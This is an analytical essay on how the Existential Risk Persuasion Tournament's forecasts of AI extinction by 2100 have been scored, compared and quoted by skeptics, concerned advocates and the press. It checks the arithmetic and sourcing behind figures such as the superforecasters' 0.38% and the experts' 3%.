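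F is the better forecaster by construction, but how many questions would it take before F had a 95% chance of a better score? Under the squared-error rule, reporting *p* when the truth is *q* costs an average of (*p* − *q*)² in extra penalty. Let ε be G's floor of 1%. G pays extra only on events whose true probability lies between 0 and ε, where the average extra penalty is ε²/3. Only a fraction ε of all events fall in that range, so G's average disadvantage over the whole set is

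ε × ε²/3 = ε³/3 ≈ 0.0000003.

Luck in how the events turn out affects scores far more than G's disadvantage does. The variance of a score on one question is about 0.1, so chance moves an average over *N* questions by about √(0.1/*N*). To make that as small as G's disadvantage, *N* has to be about 0.9/ε⁶, or a trillion. The logarithmic rule penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Under that rule G's disadvantage is about ε²/4, and the number of questions falls to around a hundred million, which is still more than any forecaster will ever answer.

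These totals depend heavily on the example's assumption that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck on the events above 1% would affect both equally and cancel out. By my reckoning, the comparison would then take on the order of 100,000 questions under either rule, and only about a thousand if every event had a true probability below 1%. Extreme exaggeration would show up even sooner. If a forecaster kept giving a 1% chance to events that practically never happen, the record would be hard to defend after 300 questions with no occurrences. If those events really had a 1% chance each, all 300 would fail to happen only 5% of the time.

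A tournament made up of rare events could catch this error, although an ordinary one, with a few hundred questions on elections and prices, could not. Even a tournament of rare events would not show whether someone who is well calibrated on rare storms or bankruptcies is also well calibrated on AI extinction, given the lack of similar past events.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring is extremely sensitive to underestimates, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns a probability of zero to something that then happens. They infer that an unsure forecaster does best to report the higher end of their range. A footnote clarifies that the rule rewards reporting the average of the range, whereas "true belief" might better mean the median. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%. However, 0.5% is also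 the right number for calculating expected deaths, so it is odd to call it inflated. The incentive also had little effect on the headline figures, because FRI did not pay participants for their own forecasts for 2100.

Forecasters can also underestimate a risk for a long time without hurting their scores. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, a forecaster who says 0% every year will score better than one who correctly says 2%, and there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in the first ten years. If superforecasters have learned from short-run questions that dramatic changes rarely happen, their good records could hide underestimates, just as G's record hides the opposite error.

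### Is it consistent to reject the numbers and prefer the lower one?

Narayanan and Kapoor write that "we shouldn't take any of these numbers too seriously," because they mostly reflect how much different samples of people worry about AI. They say any weight we do give the numbers should go to the forecasting experts' estimates, because past research found that domain experts forecast worse than people trained in forecasting. They add that even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates.

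Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently distrust both groups' forecasts and still say which they would choose if forced to. But they had just argued that predicting elections accurately doesn't make someone credible about aliens, and that AI extinction is equally unlike anything forecasters have been tested on. By that argument, the superforecasters' record on geopolitics is no reason to prefer their figure either. Narayanan and Kapoor could have defended the preference better by pointing to selection, since the experts were more likely to have come to the tournament already worried.

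Even the lower figure wouldn't support the policy these skeptics want. They oppose restrictions on AI development, and they point out that when billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% risk implies drastic measures for anyone who multiplies probabilities by deaths. At 0.38%, the expected toll is still about 30 million. Someone who accepts that arithmetic but wants to avoid its conclusion has to reject the number altogether, so the skeptics' case depends on the argument that the figures are unreliable.

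A product manager at the public forecasting website Metaculus, who had previously worked at FRI, replied to the essay in a personal capacity. The manager accepted that views on AI risk vary widely because people have different pictures of the world, but argued that numbers are still useful because they make disagreements precise, while words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers. The manager added that Narayanan and Kapoor also seem to have estimates of their own, since they claim that restricting AI would increase existential risk, which raises the question of how much, and recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates without saying what the range is.

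They had also complained that a repeat of the tournament might give different numbers. The Metaculus employee considers that an advantage, because changes in a forecast show how people are responding to new evidence. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, while some commentators were still dismissing the idea. Russia invaded on February 24. This is a good defense of forecasting in general, but a forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be checked within weeks, as the Ukraine forecasts were.

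The reply also accidentally shows that numbers can expose a mistake that words like "negligible" and "very unlikely" would have hidden. The Metaculus employee imagines a skeptic who puts AI extinction at one in a million, sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. Those figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by one in a thousand is already ten in a million, before counting the chance of extinction without the attack.

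One reader of the essay asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not if it is high, given that the estimates could be wrong in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably appeal again to the burden of proof, which is a principle about government rather than forecasting. Another reader strengthened the unreliability argument by pointing out that AI has no natural baseline like an asteroid's chance of impact if nobody tries to deflect it, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them sell. A government therefore can't work out from a single probability of extinction how much a particular policy would reduce the risk.

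### What did the superforecasters beat?

The deference argument relies on the claim that superforecasters have outperformed experts. The evidence comes mostly from a four-year tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran in the early 2010s. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, entered a team of volunteers and won. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes margins of 60% over the official control group in the first year and 78% in the second, and of 30% to 70% over rival university teams.

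None of those opponents were experts on the subjects of the questions. The claim about experts comes from a separate comparison with a prediction market inside the intelligence services, where analysts with access to secret information traded on the outcomes of events. The market's prices served as probabilities. AI Impacts gives the superforecasters' margin over that market as 25% or 30%. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research reviewed the evidence, and technicalities and Yagudin (2022), in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, called it a common misconception that superforecasters had beaten the analysts by 30%.

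Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, largely agreed. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler wrote on its behalf, in *Comparing superforecasting and the intelligence community*, that its best methods were 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market over 139 questions in 2013 and 2014. But the winning forecasts came from a mixture of superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, and the company has no data on whether individual superforecasters were more accurate than individual analysts.

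The two sides had also combined their forecasts in different ways. The analysts' figure was the price in a market that seems to have had little trading. The Good Judgment figure came from an algorithm that gave more weight to people with good records, relevant expertise and suitable psychological profiles, and then "extremized" the result, pushing it toward 0% or 100%. One way is to square the odds, so that an average forecast of 70%, or 7 to 3, becomes 49 to 9, or about 84%. The researchers picked this algorithm after seeing how about twenty had performed, though they reported that several others did almost as well.

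When technicalities and Yagudin made a like-for-like comparison, the volunteers' advantage over the analysts mostly disappeared. The volunteers' prediction market did about as well as the analysts', and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offered indirect evidence for the advantage. The accuracy of a market made up only of superforecasters was statistically indistinguishable from that of the algorithm that had beaten the analysts a year earlier. This is suggestive, but it combines results from two years and two sets of questions.

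It's also unclear whether the analysts were experts on what they were forecasting. A commenter on the Arb review, who had co-written a paper on geopolitical forecasting, pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, might have been betting on the price of the ruble.

FRI avoided the aggregation problem in the XPT by taking the median of each group, so the comparison between 0.38% and 3% is fair in that respect. For the deference argument, however, this means that the 0.38% is not the kind of forecast that won the IARPA tournament. Extremizing both medians by squaring the odds would lower the experts' 3% to about 0.1% and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.0015%. Nobody should quote those numbers, because extremizing helps when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence, and the XPT's participants had spent months sharing theirs. But they show how much the method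 of combining forecasts can matter when the probabilities are small.

Technicalities and Yagudin found few other direct tests. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The reviewers thought that expertise might help more in a technical field such as machine learning, but they were only 40% confident of this. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected that most of the research they cited did not include superforecasters, and said that the best results come from using superforecasters and experts together.

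### Does the skill reach to 2100?

Even if the superforecasters had clearly beaten the analysts, they would have done so on questions that closed within months. Hadshar cautioned that such a record is weak evidence of skill at forecasting a technical, distant and unprecedented event like AI extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 of the XPT's short-run questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

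The superforecasters may still be right about AI, since they may be less prone to groupthink and have practice resisting vivid stories. Those are reasons to take their 0.38% estimate seriously, but a demonstrated record on similar questions would be a stronger one.

A more promising version of the deference argument ignores the labels and looks at who had the best reciprocal scores inside the tournament. These people were less worried than their peers:

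| Group | Number of people | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, best fifth | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| Superforecasters, all | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Domain experts, best fifth | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |
| Domain experts, all | 30 (29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |

Among these top scorers, the experts' median extinction forecast is 2.7 times the superforecasters', compared with 7.9 times for the full groups. Both top-scorer medians are lower than the 0.38% that skeptics usually quote. Hadshar and FRI consider it plausible that people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate in general, and say that if so, the low numbers deserve more weight.

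They caution that nobody has tested that link over many decades, and that the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may simply know how their friends think.

The experts' result could also be partly circular. People tend to assume that others share their opinions, so an expert who thought the risk was about 0.3% would have guessed the superforecasters' median well without any special insight. Choosing the experts who guessed best would then mean choosing those who already agreed with the superforecasters, regardless of who was right about AI.

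The samples are also tiny. The median of five experts is one person's answer, the third-highest. If the five were drawn at random from a larger population of such experts, even the range from their lowest answer to their highest would have only a 94% chance of containing that population's median.

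## How have concerned advocates used the figures?

Both headline figures are lower than the estimates many people worried about AI would give. AISafety.info's *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an undated answer by specialists and volunteers, quotes estimates of about 20% from the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace. Neither was estimating exactly what the tournament asked. Concerned advocates still cite the tournament, and most of them give both medians.

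Some concerned advocates present the 3% as expert opinion. Some argue that even the superforecasters' 0.38% is alarming. Others argue that the 0.38% should be discounted because the superforecasters knew too little about AI or answered too early. An advocate can hold all three positions consistently, because a risk can be alarming at 0.38% and probably be higher than that. But many of the reasons for discounting the superforecasters also apply to the experts, so anyone who relies on the 3% has to choose among those reasons carefully.

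### The 3% as expert opinion

In July 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, published *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* by Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi. The article cites the tournament in a list of what informed people think about the danger. The list also includes a 2023 statement, signed by prominent AI scientists and company heads, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another item is a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers, in which the median researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." The tournament comes last, with estimates of 3% from "AI experts" and "just 0.38%" from superforecasters.

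Next to the other estimates on the list, the 3% looks like a second survey of the profession that roughly agrees with the first. It came from 29 volunteers, and many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, the movement that 80,000 Hours grew out of. The questions also differed, since an outcome can be extremely bad without killing everyone. Fenwick and Qureshi do say that they feel very uncertain, and they report that the reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's study of the same danger gave estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. But their list doesn't mention that the first survey had about a hundred times as many experts as the second.

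The campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, gives the superforecasters' lower figure more prominence than the experts', although the higher one would seem to suit its campaign better. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, an undated table of people's estimates of a very bad outcome from AI, lists only the superforecasters in the main entry and puts the experts' 3% and 12% in a note beneath it. The table seems to run from the highest estimate to the lowest, with more familiar risks included for comparison. The superforecasters are near the bottom, just after the risk of BASE jumping every week for a year and just before Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who thinks the danger is smaller than that from an asteroid.

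Some advocates have used the figures more selectively. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announcement complained of often seeing a median AI expert's 2% cited as a reason to take AI risk seriously, though the reader did not name the survey. Advocates can fairly report the 3% as the median of about 30 AI experts in 2022, but writing that "experts think" the risk is 3% implies a much broader group, and much more agreement, than FRI found.

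### Arguing from the superforecasters' figure

One argument for concern starts from 0.38%, the figure that skeptics prefer. A probability of 0.38%, or about 1 in 263, means some 30 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Spread over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, that is about 390,000 deaths a year. The 0.38% figure also excludes disasters that would kill many people but not everyone. The superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe was 2.13%, which leaves roughly 1.75 percentage points for catastrophes short of extinction. Each of those would kill at least 800 million people, adding at least another 14 million expected deaths.

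Few of the people who argue that even a low probability of extinction justifies concern multiply that probability by the number of lives at stake. AISafety.info calls even the lowest estimates "worryingly high" and cites the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who puts the existential risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 at only 0.4% and still thinks major efforts to reduce it are justified. 80,000 Hours says that even a 1% chance of something like human extinction deserves to be taken very seriously. That is 2.6 times the superforecasters' median, so someone who trusts the superforecasters could agree and still question whether their lower figure warrants the same concern. PauseAI ends its list of estimates by telling readers that, however high their own estimate is, they probably agree that AI companies shouldn't be allowed to gamble with our future.

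The fullest calculation is by Hazem (2026), a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania who was deciding on a career. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, he tried to work out how much good one more AI safety researcher would do, using assumptions that a skeptic could accept. He starts from the probability of an AI catastrophe and assumes that each doubling of total safety research cuts that probability by 5% in relative terms. He then estimates the new researcher's share of the research and counts only 30% of that share, because someone else might have done the job equally well.

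The result depends heavily on how many people Hazem counts. He includes future generations as well as the living, assuming 3.3 billion births per generation, a 2% chance in each generation that humanity dies out for some other reason, and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would be permanent. That comes to about 90 billion people. He converts the lives saved into dollars at $4,000 each, roughly what the charity evaluator GiveWell says its best charities need to save a life.

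With his default probability of 0.75%, an AI safety career is worth about $5.1 million a year in donations to those charities. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is worth about $2.5 million, which is still more than almost anyone could donate. But counting only the 8 billion people now alive would reduce the $2.5 million to around $220,000. Someone who doesn't accept the 90 billion figure could reasonably decide to earn money and give it away instead.

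The 0.75% was a mistake. Hazem had attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety. Critics of deference to superforecasters have cited that group's 25% estimate of an AI takeover. In May 2026, forty days after Hazem posted the calculation, a member of Samotsvety told him that 0.75% was lower than any member's forecast. Hazem replied that he didn't know where the number had come from and probably hadn't checked it while using the AI model Claude to find sources. He now endorses the post only as a way of showing what skeptical assumptions imply. The Samotsvety member thought that the correction strengthened the case for safety work and that the original numbers were still a conservative estimate.

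#### What the expected deaths leave out

An expected value is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it. If the 0.38% could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction, the 30 million could be anything from 300,000 to 3 billion. If the true risk were a thousand times lower, Hazem's $2.5 million a year would fall to $2,500, which plenty of ordinary people give to charity. This is partly why Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments acting on such figures.

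A concerned advocate can reply that being unsure about a risk doesn't make it small. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is practically zero and a 10% chance that the superforecasters are right. The expected number of deaths is still 3 million. To bring that number close to zero, they would have to be confident that the risk is tiny, and the unreliability of the forecasts doesn't justify such confidence. But the same argument works for any frightening number somebody makes up, since we can rarely be certain that the number is wrong, so the reply depends on having an independent reason to give the forecasts even 10% credence. The tournament is a better reason than one person's guess, but people who reject its methods won't find it convincing.

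Advocates also tend to treat the superforecasters' median of 0.38% as a floor, although half of the superforecasters gave a lower answer. Hazem lists a risk below 0.38% among the things a person might have to believe to reject a career in AI safety, and describes it as lower than the superforecasters' estimate. Karger told Rodriguez that three superforecasters had declined his invitation to the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and would rather do crossword puzzles. If many others agreed, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general. Karger thought that some of the most worried experts might have stayed away too, because they were busy working on the risks.

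The superforecasters put the risk of AI extinction at 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so about 92% of their risk, and of the 30 million expected deaths, falls in the second half of the century. For the AI experts, the share is about 63%. Advocates who cite the superforecasters to argue for urgent measures should explain why the work can't wait. They could argue that safety research takes decades or that early decisions about AI will be hard to reverse, but they would need evidence beyond the 0.38% estimate.

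Finally, a large number of expected deaths is not evidence that a particular response will help. In a comment on Hazem's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers about AI, said that the effect of a person's work on AI will easily outweigh the effect of everything else they do, and that the hard part is making it positive. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, argued that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. If they are right, a higher probability of extinction increases the estimated harm from a bad project.

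### Explaining the low figure away

Many concerned advocates don't believe the superforecasters' 0.38%. 80,000 Hours writes that, since the tournament and the other surveys on its list, evidence has accumulated that very powerful AI is closer than people thought. It thinks this probably raises the risk, because there may be less time to solve the problems. It applies the same argument to the experts' 3%.

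AISafety.info suggests in a footnote that the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction from AI may largely follow from their doubts about the technology. The superforecasters gave only a 3.75% chance that AI would be transformative by 2070, meaning that the world economy would grow by at least 15% in a single year. They also underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

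The superforecasters expected capable machines, though not explosive economic growth. Karger said that their median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, compared with 2046 for the AI experts. He found it striking that the groups disagreed so much about the danger while both expected rapid progress. So at least part of the disagreement must be about what happens after advanced AI arrives.

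Rodriguez told Karger that before the tournament she would have been excited to hear what superforecasters thought, because they are good at thinking in probabilities. When she learned that their estimates were lower than the experts', and on some risks lower than her own, she wanted to give the experts more weight. "So I'm suspicious of myself there," she said.

### Scott Alexander's attempt

Scott Alexander examined possible excuses for disagreeing with the forecasts at length in his July 2023 article on the tournament. He had previously estimated a 33% chance of AI extinction, about 87 times the superforecasters' median and 11 times the AI experts'. He wrote that the study could have been designed to make him sweat. He usually feels free to disagree with official experts when they have bad incentives or don't understand statistics, but the tournament's participants seemed to have neither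 problem.

Some of Alexander's readers had suggested that the incentives were bad because nobody could collect a prize if humanity went extinct. Alexander rejected this because FRI had paid participants mainly for other things and they could gain very little by distorting a forecast. He also ruled out carelessness.

He then asked whether the forecasts were out of date. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the superforecasters had already been wrong about how much companies would spend on training AI. To estimate how much a new tournament might differ, Alexander used the forecasting website Metaculus, where the estimate for an AI catastrophe had risen from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022. If the superforecasters had raised their estimates by the same factor, their 2.13% for catastrophe would have become about 5%. Their 0.38% for extinction would have become roughly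 1%, which is still far from 33%. Alexander doubted they would change even that much. FRI had asked a few participants again in May 2023, and most hadn't changed their minds.

He also tried to reconstruct how the superforecasters had reached such a low number. From their answers, he guessed that they saw about an 80% chance of human-level AI by 2100 and would put the chance of superintelligence after that at around 50%, which gives a 40% chance of superintelligence this century. He thought this was enough to explain why they worried less than Metaculus users about an AI catastrophe, even if they were no more optimistic about controlling such systems. It didn't explain their extinction figure, so he concluded that they must expect most AI disasters to leave survivors. If his guesses are right, the superforecasters' extinction figure of 0.38% implies a risk of about 1% once superintelligence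 exists (0.38% / 0.4). Someone who started from 33% would need to disagree with them about much more than whether superintelligence will arrive.

#### Why he moved only part of the way

Alexander was left with the explanation that the participants did not understand the subject well enough. He relied on Peter McCluskey's account of his teammates' doubts, and said that their objections about causality and hype "really don't impress me." He suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them.

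He still felt some pressure to defer. He wishes that people who distrust vaccines would trust experts over their own reasoning, so refusing to do the same seemed hypocritical. As a compromise, he considered acting on the experts' opinion in public while keeping track of his private estimate, so that other people wouldn't count the same evidence twice by updating on his opinion. He eventually lowered his estimate from 33% to between 20% and 25%, which he described as the lowest number he could bring himself to believe. He joked that he was following the example of the participants, who had also refused to change their minds when they met people who disagreed with them.

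The size of this concession depends on how it is measured. A weighted average of 33% and 0.38% falls between 20% and 25% if the superforecasters get between a quarter and two fifths of the weight. On a log-odds scale, which treats a move from 1% to 2% as about as large as a move from 33% to 50%, they get only 8% to 14% of the weight for the same range. Log-odds are probably the better measure for probabilities this far apart, and by that measure Alexander mostly kept his own view.

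### Would a welcome result get the same scrutiny?

To his credit, Alexander rejected several explanations that would have helped his case, but the one he kept has less support than those he rejected. His sample of the superforecasters' reasoning came mainly from one participant who disagreed with them and had seen only a fraction of the debate. The teams' written summaries, which Hadshar collected, contain arguments that Alexander doesn't discuss, for example that AI might improve security as well as weaken it, that AI systems might help with safety research, or that an AI seeking resources might look for them in space.

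If the superforecasters had said 33%, concerned advocates would more likely have pointed to their record than asked how much they knew about machine learning or whether they had absorbed the best arguments for the other side. The treatment of the experts' 3% gives some indication of this, because McCluskey's complaint about missing expertise was aimed at the experts. A writer who accepts his account as a reason to ignore the superforecasters' 0.38% should also trust the 3% less. Alexander is consistent, since he resists both figures. 80,000 Hours and AISafety.info don't mention how FRI recruited the experts, though it is the most obvious reason to think the 3% too high.

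Skeptics have been no more careful. Those who told everyone to defer to the 0.38% didn't ask whether the superforecasters' skill extends to forecasts about 2100. Bias isn't the only cause of lax checking, since Hazem's mistaken 0.75% was much less favorable to his conclusion than the true figure. He may have accepted it because it looked suitably cautious.

### Findings that concerned advocates seldom quote

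Two other results from FRI's surveys support the concerned side more directly than the headline figures do, and both come partly from the superforecasters.

FRI surveyed the participants before and after the tournament and asked them to divide resources among the risks. One question gave them an extra $10,000 to spend on avoiding existential risk, and another gave them 100 new researchers who could work in any field. A third asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. Across the two groups, two surveys and three questions, AI received the largest share in eleven of the twelve sets of answers. The exception was the superforecasters' division of the $50 billion after the tournament.

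Hadshar and FRI suggest that the participants considered AI underfunded, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons deserved more money overall than AI did. If so, a superforecaster who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38% can still think the next dollar for reducing existential risks should go to AI. The result doesn't show that the superforecasters would have taken the money from other good causes, such as malaria prevention, because the questions were only about money set aside for catastrophic risks.

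The other result is that their forecasts jumped when FRI asked them to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. FRI also asked about transformative AI, with the same 15% growth threshold, and about extinction by 2200. These are the medians for the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts who answered the survey.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 (tournament forecast) | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
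| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

Over the longer period, the two groups differ by a factor of only about two. Concerned advocates who think that AGI is coming soon could fairly say that the 1% better reflects the superforecasters' view of the world these advocates expect than the 0.38% does. However, part of the increase from 0.38% to 1% may come from the change of question. The 1% also limits how much AISafety.info's footnote can explain. The superforecasters were doubtful about transformative AI, but even when FRI told them to assume it, their estimate remained well below the 20% that Christiano and Grace give.

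The forecasts also fit together badly. Someone who gives AGI by 2070 a probability of *p*, and extinction a 1% probability if that happens, should put the overall probability of extinction at *p* × 1% or more. The superforecasters' overall estimate of 0.225% therefore implies that *p* is at most 22.5%. But their median date for advanced AI was 2060, so at least half of them thought it more likely than not by then. On those dates, their overall estimate should have been at least 0.5%. The AI experts' estimates have the same problem. Their figures of 2% overall and 6% if AGI arrives by 2070 imply a *p* of at most a third, but their median date was 2046.

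Part of the explanation may be that AGI as the survey defined it is harder to build than the system FRI described in the tournament. Medians also don't have to follow a rule that each individual's forecasts should, and the change of question pushes in the same direction. A concerned advocate could still argue that the superforecasters hadn't taken their own expectations about AI into account when they estimated the risk of extinction.

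Hardly anyone makes that argument or mentions the allocation results. Neither finding appears in 80,000 Hours' list of estimates, AISafety.info's answer, PauseAI's table or Hazem's post. Alexander reproduces a passage about the rise to 1% but leaves out the allocation of resources. 80,000 Hours did look for common ground between the two sides in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, a newsletter promoting the interview with Karger. It reported that even skeptics saw a 30% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years. But that figure came from a later FRI study with 22 participants, and the newsletter lists it under the tournament's medians without distinguishing the two studies.

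## What happened to the numbers as the press and reference pages repeated them?

FRI released its report on 10 July 2023, and at least two large publications covered it the same day. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* (2023) was about AI, while Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast* (Matthews, 2023) covered all the dangers in the tournament. The two articles gave different numbers, though neither headline favored the superforecasters or the experts.

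The Economist printed both groups' median forecasts for AI catastrophe and AI extinction by 2100, and only rounded the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe to 2.1%. Matthews opened with the totals for all causes, which are 6% for extinction and 20% for catastrophe among experts, and 1% and 9% among superforecasters. He later gave the AI experts' 3% for extinction from AI, but never the superforecasters' 0.38%. A reader comparing the two groups on AI would probably have set the 3% beside the 1% and concluded that the experts were three times as worried, when the true ratio is 7.9. Using the 1% also implies 80 million expected deaths instead of 30 million. Matthews's figures are accurate, but his selection makes the superforecasters look more worried about AI than they were.

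Matthews reported some results that other writers leave out. Experts on other dangers gave a median of 2% for AI extinction, not far below the AI experts' 3%. The gap was proportionally larger for nuclear war, where specialists gave 0.55% and other experts 0.19%. At least one biology expert admitted to copying other people's AI forecasts, so the 2% may not be independent support for the 3%. The AI experts who answered FRI's later survey also had a tournament median of 2%, and the two figures are easily confused.

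FRI also identified the third of all participants most concerned about AI and the third least concerned. Their median estimates of the chance of extinction were 11% and 0.115%, a ratio of about 96. If FRI sorted people by those same answers, these are roughly the 83rd and 17th percentiles of the whole tournament, so they measure how widely participants disagreed. Readers could mistake the 0.115% for the superforecasters' estimate if an article omits the actual figure, 0.38%. According to the passage Matthews quotes from the report, the least concerned third thought that such an extraordinary claim needed extraordinary evidence, while the most concerned third expected the skeptics to explain why AI was *not* dangerous.

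Matthews compared the totals with everyday risks to make them vivid, but this introduced another distortion because the risks covered different periods. He wrote that, on the experts' estimate, humanity has worse odds of surviving to 2100 than a man with prostate cancer has of living another five years. The experts' 6% covers 78 years, which would be about 0.4% per five years if spread evenly. He also wrote that the superforecasters think extinction is more likely than an average person being audited by the US tax authority. Their 1% averages about 0.013% a year, while a taxpayer can be audited every year. The superforecasters didn't spread the risk evenly, since their total for extinction by 2030 was only 0.01%.

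### The qualifications that disappeared

*The Extinction Tournament*, published on Astral Codex Ten later that month, kept more of the detail than most accounts did. Digital Watch, a site about digital policy, kept among the least in *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, a short summary of the Economist article.

| Account | AI extinction medians | Catastrophe means over 10% dead | Extinction means under 5,000 left | Forecasts date from 2022 | Number of AI experts |
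|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matthews | Experts' only | Yes | No | No | 32 |
| Digital Watch | Both | No | No | No | No |
| Astral Codex Ten | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Leaving out the 5,000-survivor threshold for extinction matters least. An event that killed all but 5,000 of eight billion people would differ from extinction by less than one person in a million, so hardly any forecast would change without the threshold. Leaving out the definition of catastrophe does more harm. Digital Watch reports that AI experts see a 12% chance of an "AI-caused catastrophe" but doesn't say that this means at least 800 million deaths, so a reader could easily imagine a bad cyberattack. That omission helps skeptics because it makes the forecast sound milder than it was.

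Leaving out the year probably helps them too. Matthews described the results as just released, four months after GPT-4's launch, and didn't say when the forecasts were made. Forecasting had closed a month before ChatGPT came out, but his readers could reasonably have assumed that the participants had seen it and still weren't very worried.

Leaving out the sample sizes helps the concerned side, because "AI experts" without a number sounds like the whole profession. Matthews gives 32, the number of AI experts who took part, but the 3% comes from 29 of them. Some writers, such as Wash Park Prophet, also leave "public" unqualified when they note that the public gave higher numbers than the superforecasters. Bridget Williams, in another post written with FRI, specifies that the public survey alongside the tournament was of college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States.

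Digital Watch also takes the experts as the standard by asking in its headline why the superforecasters are so optimistic, when it could equally have asked why the experts are so pessimistic.

### Matthews's reasons for doubt

Matthews gave readers several reasons to distrust the figures, most of which suggest the risk is lower. He noted that people knew less about AI than about the other threats, and that estimates seemed to fall as knowledge grew, so he expected the AI estimate to fall too. But he based this on comparing different threats at one moment. Asteroids may get low estimates because impacts are rare, regardless of what astronomers have learned about them, and learning more about a threat can also raise the estimate.

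Matthews also cited an argument by Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and J. Zachary Mazlish. If investors expected human-level AI soon, they would expect to be much richer and would save less, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. Rates weren't extraordinarily high, so investors apparently didn't expect it soon. Matthews conceded that in December 2019 markets had failed to foresee the pandemic. Even if the markets were right about AI, the argument has little bearing on the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate, because they put almost all of that risk after 2050.

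He objected that the superforecasters had earned that title in tournaments between 2011 and 2015, and he quoted FRI's admission that methods that worked then might not suit other periods. Few of the people who defer to the 0.38% figure mention this useful caveat.

His remark about groupthink contains a copying error. He gave 42% as the share of "respondents" who had attended effective altruism meetups, but that was the figure for the experts. Across all 169 participants, it was about a quarter. The error hides the difference between the experts and the other participants, which is the basis of the skeptics' best argument about recruitment.

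On 5 September 2025, Vox returned to the subject with an article headlined "A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress ..." The headline refers to forecasts of AI progress, but someone who read nothing else could think the extinction figures had been proved wrong, which nobody will be able to check for decades.

### Mistakes in FRI's own post

Some of the errors began in the post by Hadshar and FRI, which is the most convenient place to find the AI medians. Its table is correct, but several sentences around the table are not. The post swaps the participant counts, which Williams reports correctly. The swap doesn't affect any median, but dropout rates calculated from the swapped counts would be 10% for superforecasters and 56% for experts, instead of 19% and 51%.

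The ratios are a bigger problem. Each of these statements in the post can be checked against the figures in its own tables:

| Statement in the post | Ratio from its tables |
|---|---|
| Experts' AI catastrophe forecast is "around four times" the superforecasters' | 5.6 |
| Experts' AI extinction forecast is "around 10 times" the superforecasters' | 7.9 |
| Superforecasters put AI extinction by 2050 about ten times above nuclear extinction | 3 |
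| The same, by 2100 | 5.1 |
| Toby Ord agrees with the superforecasters on this ratio | 100 |

The first two errors matter in combination. If the groups differed by a factor of 4 over catastrophe and 10 over extinction, the disagreement over catastrophe would account for about 60% of the disagreement over extinction on a logarithmic scale, and the rest would be about whether anyone survives a catastrophe. With the correct ratios, the share is about 84%. Neither side gains from the error, but anyone who relied on the two rounded ratios would overestimate how much the groups disagreed about survival.

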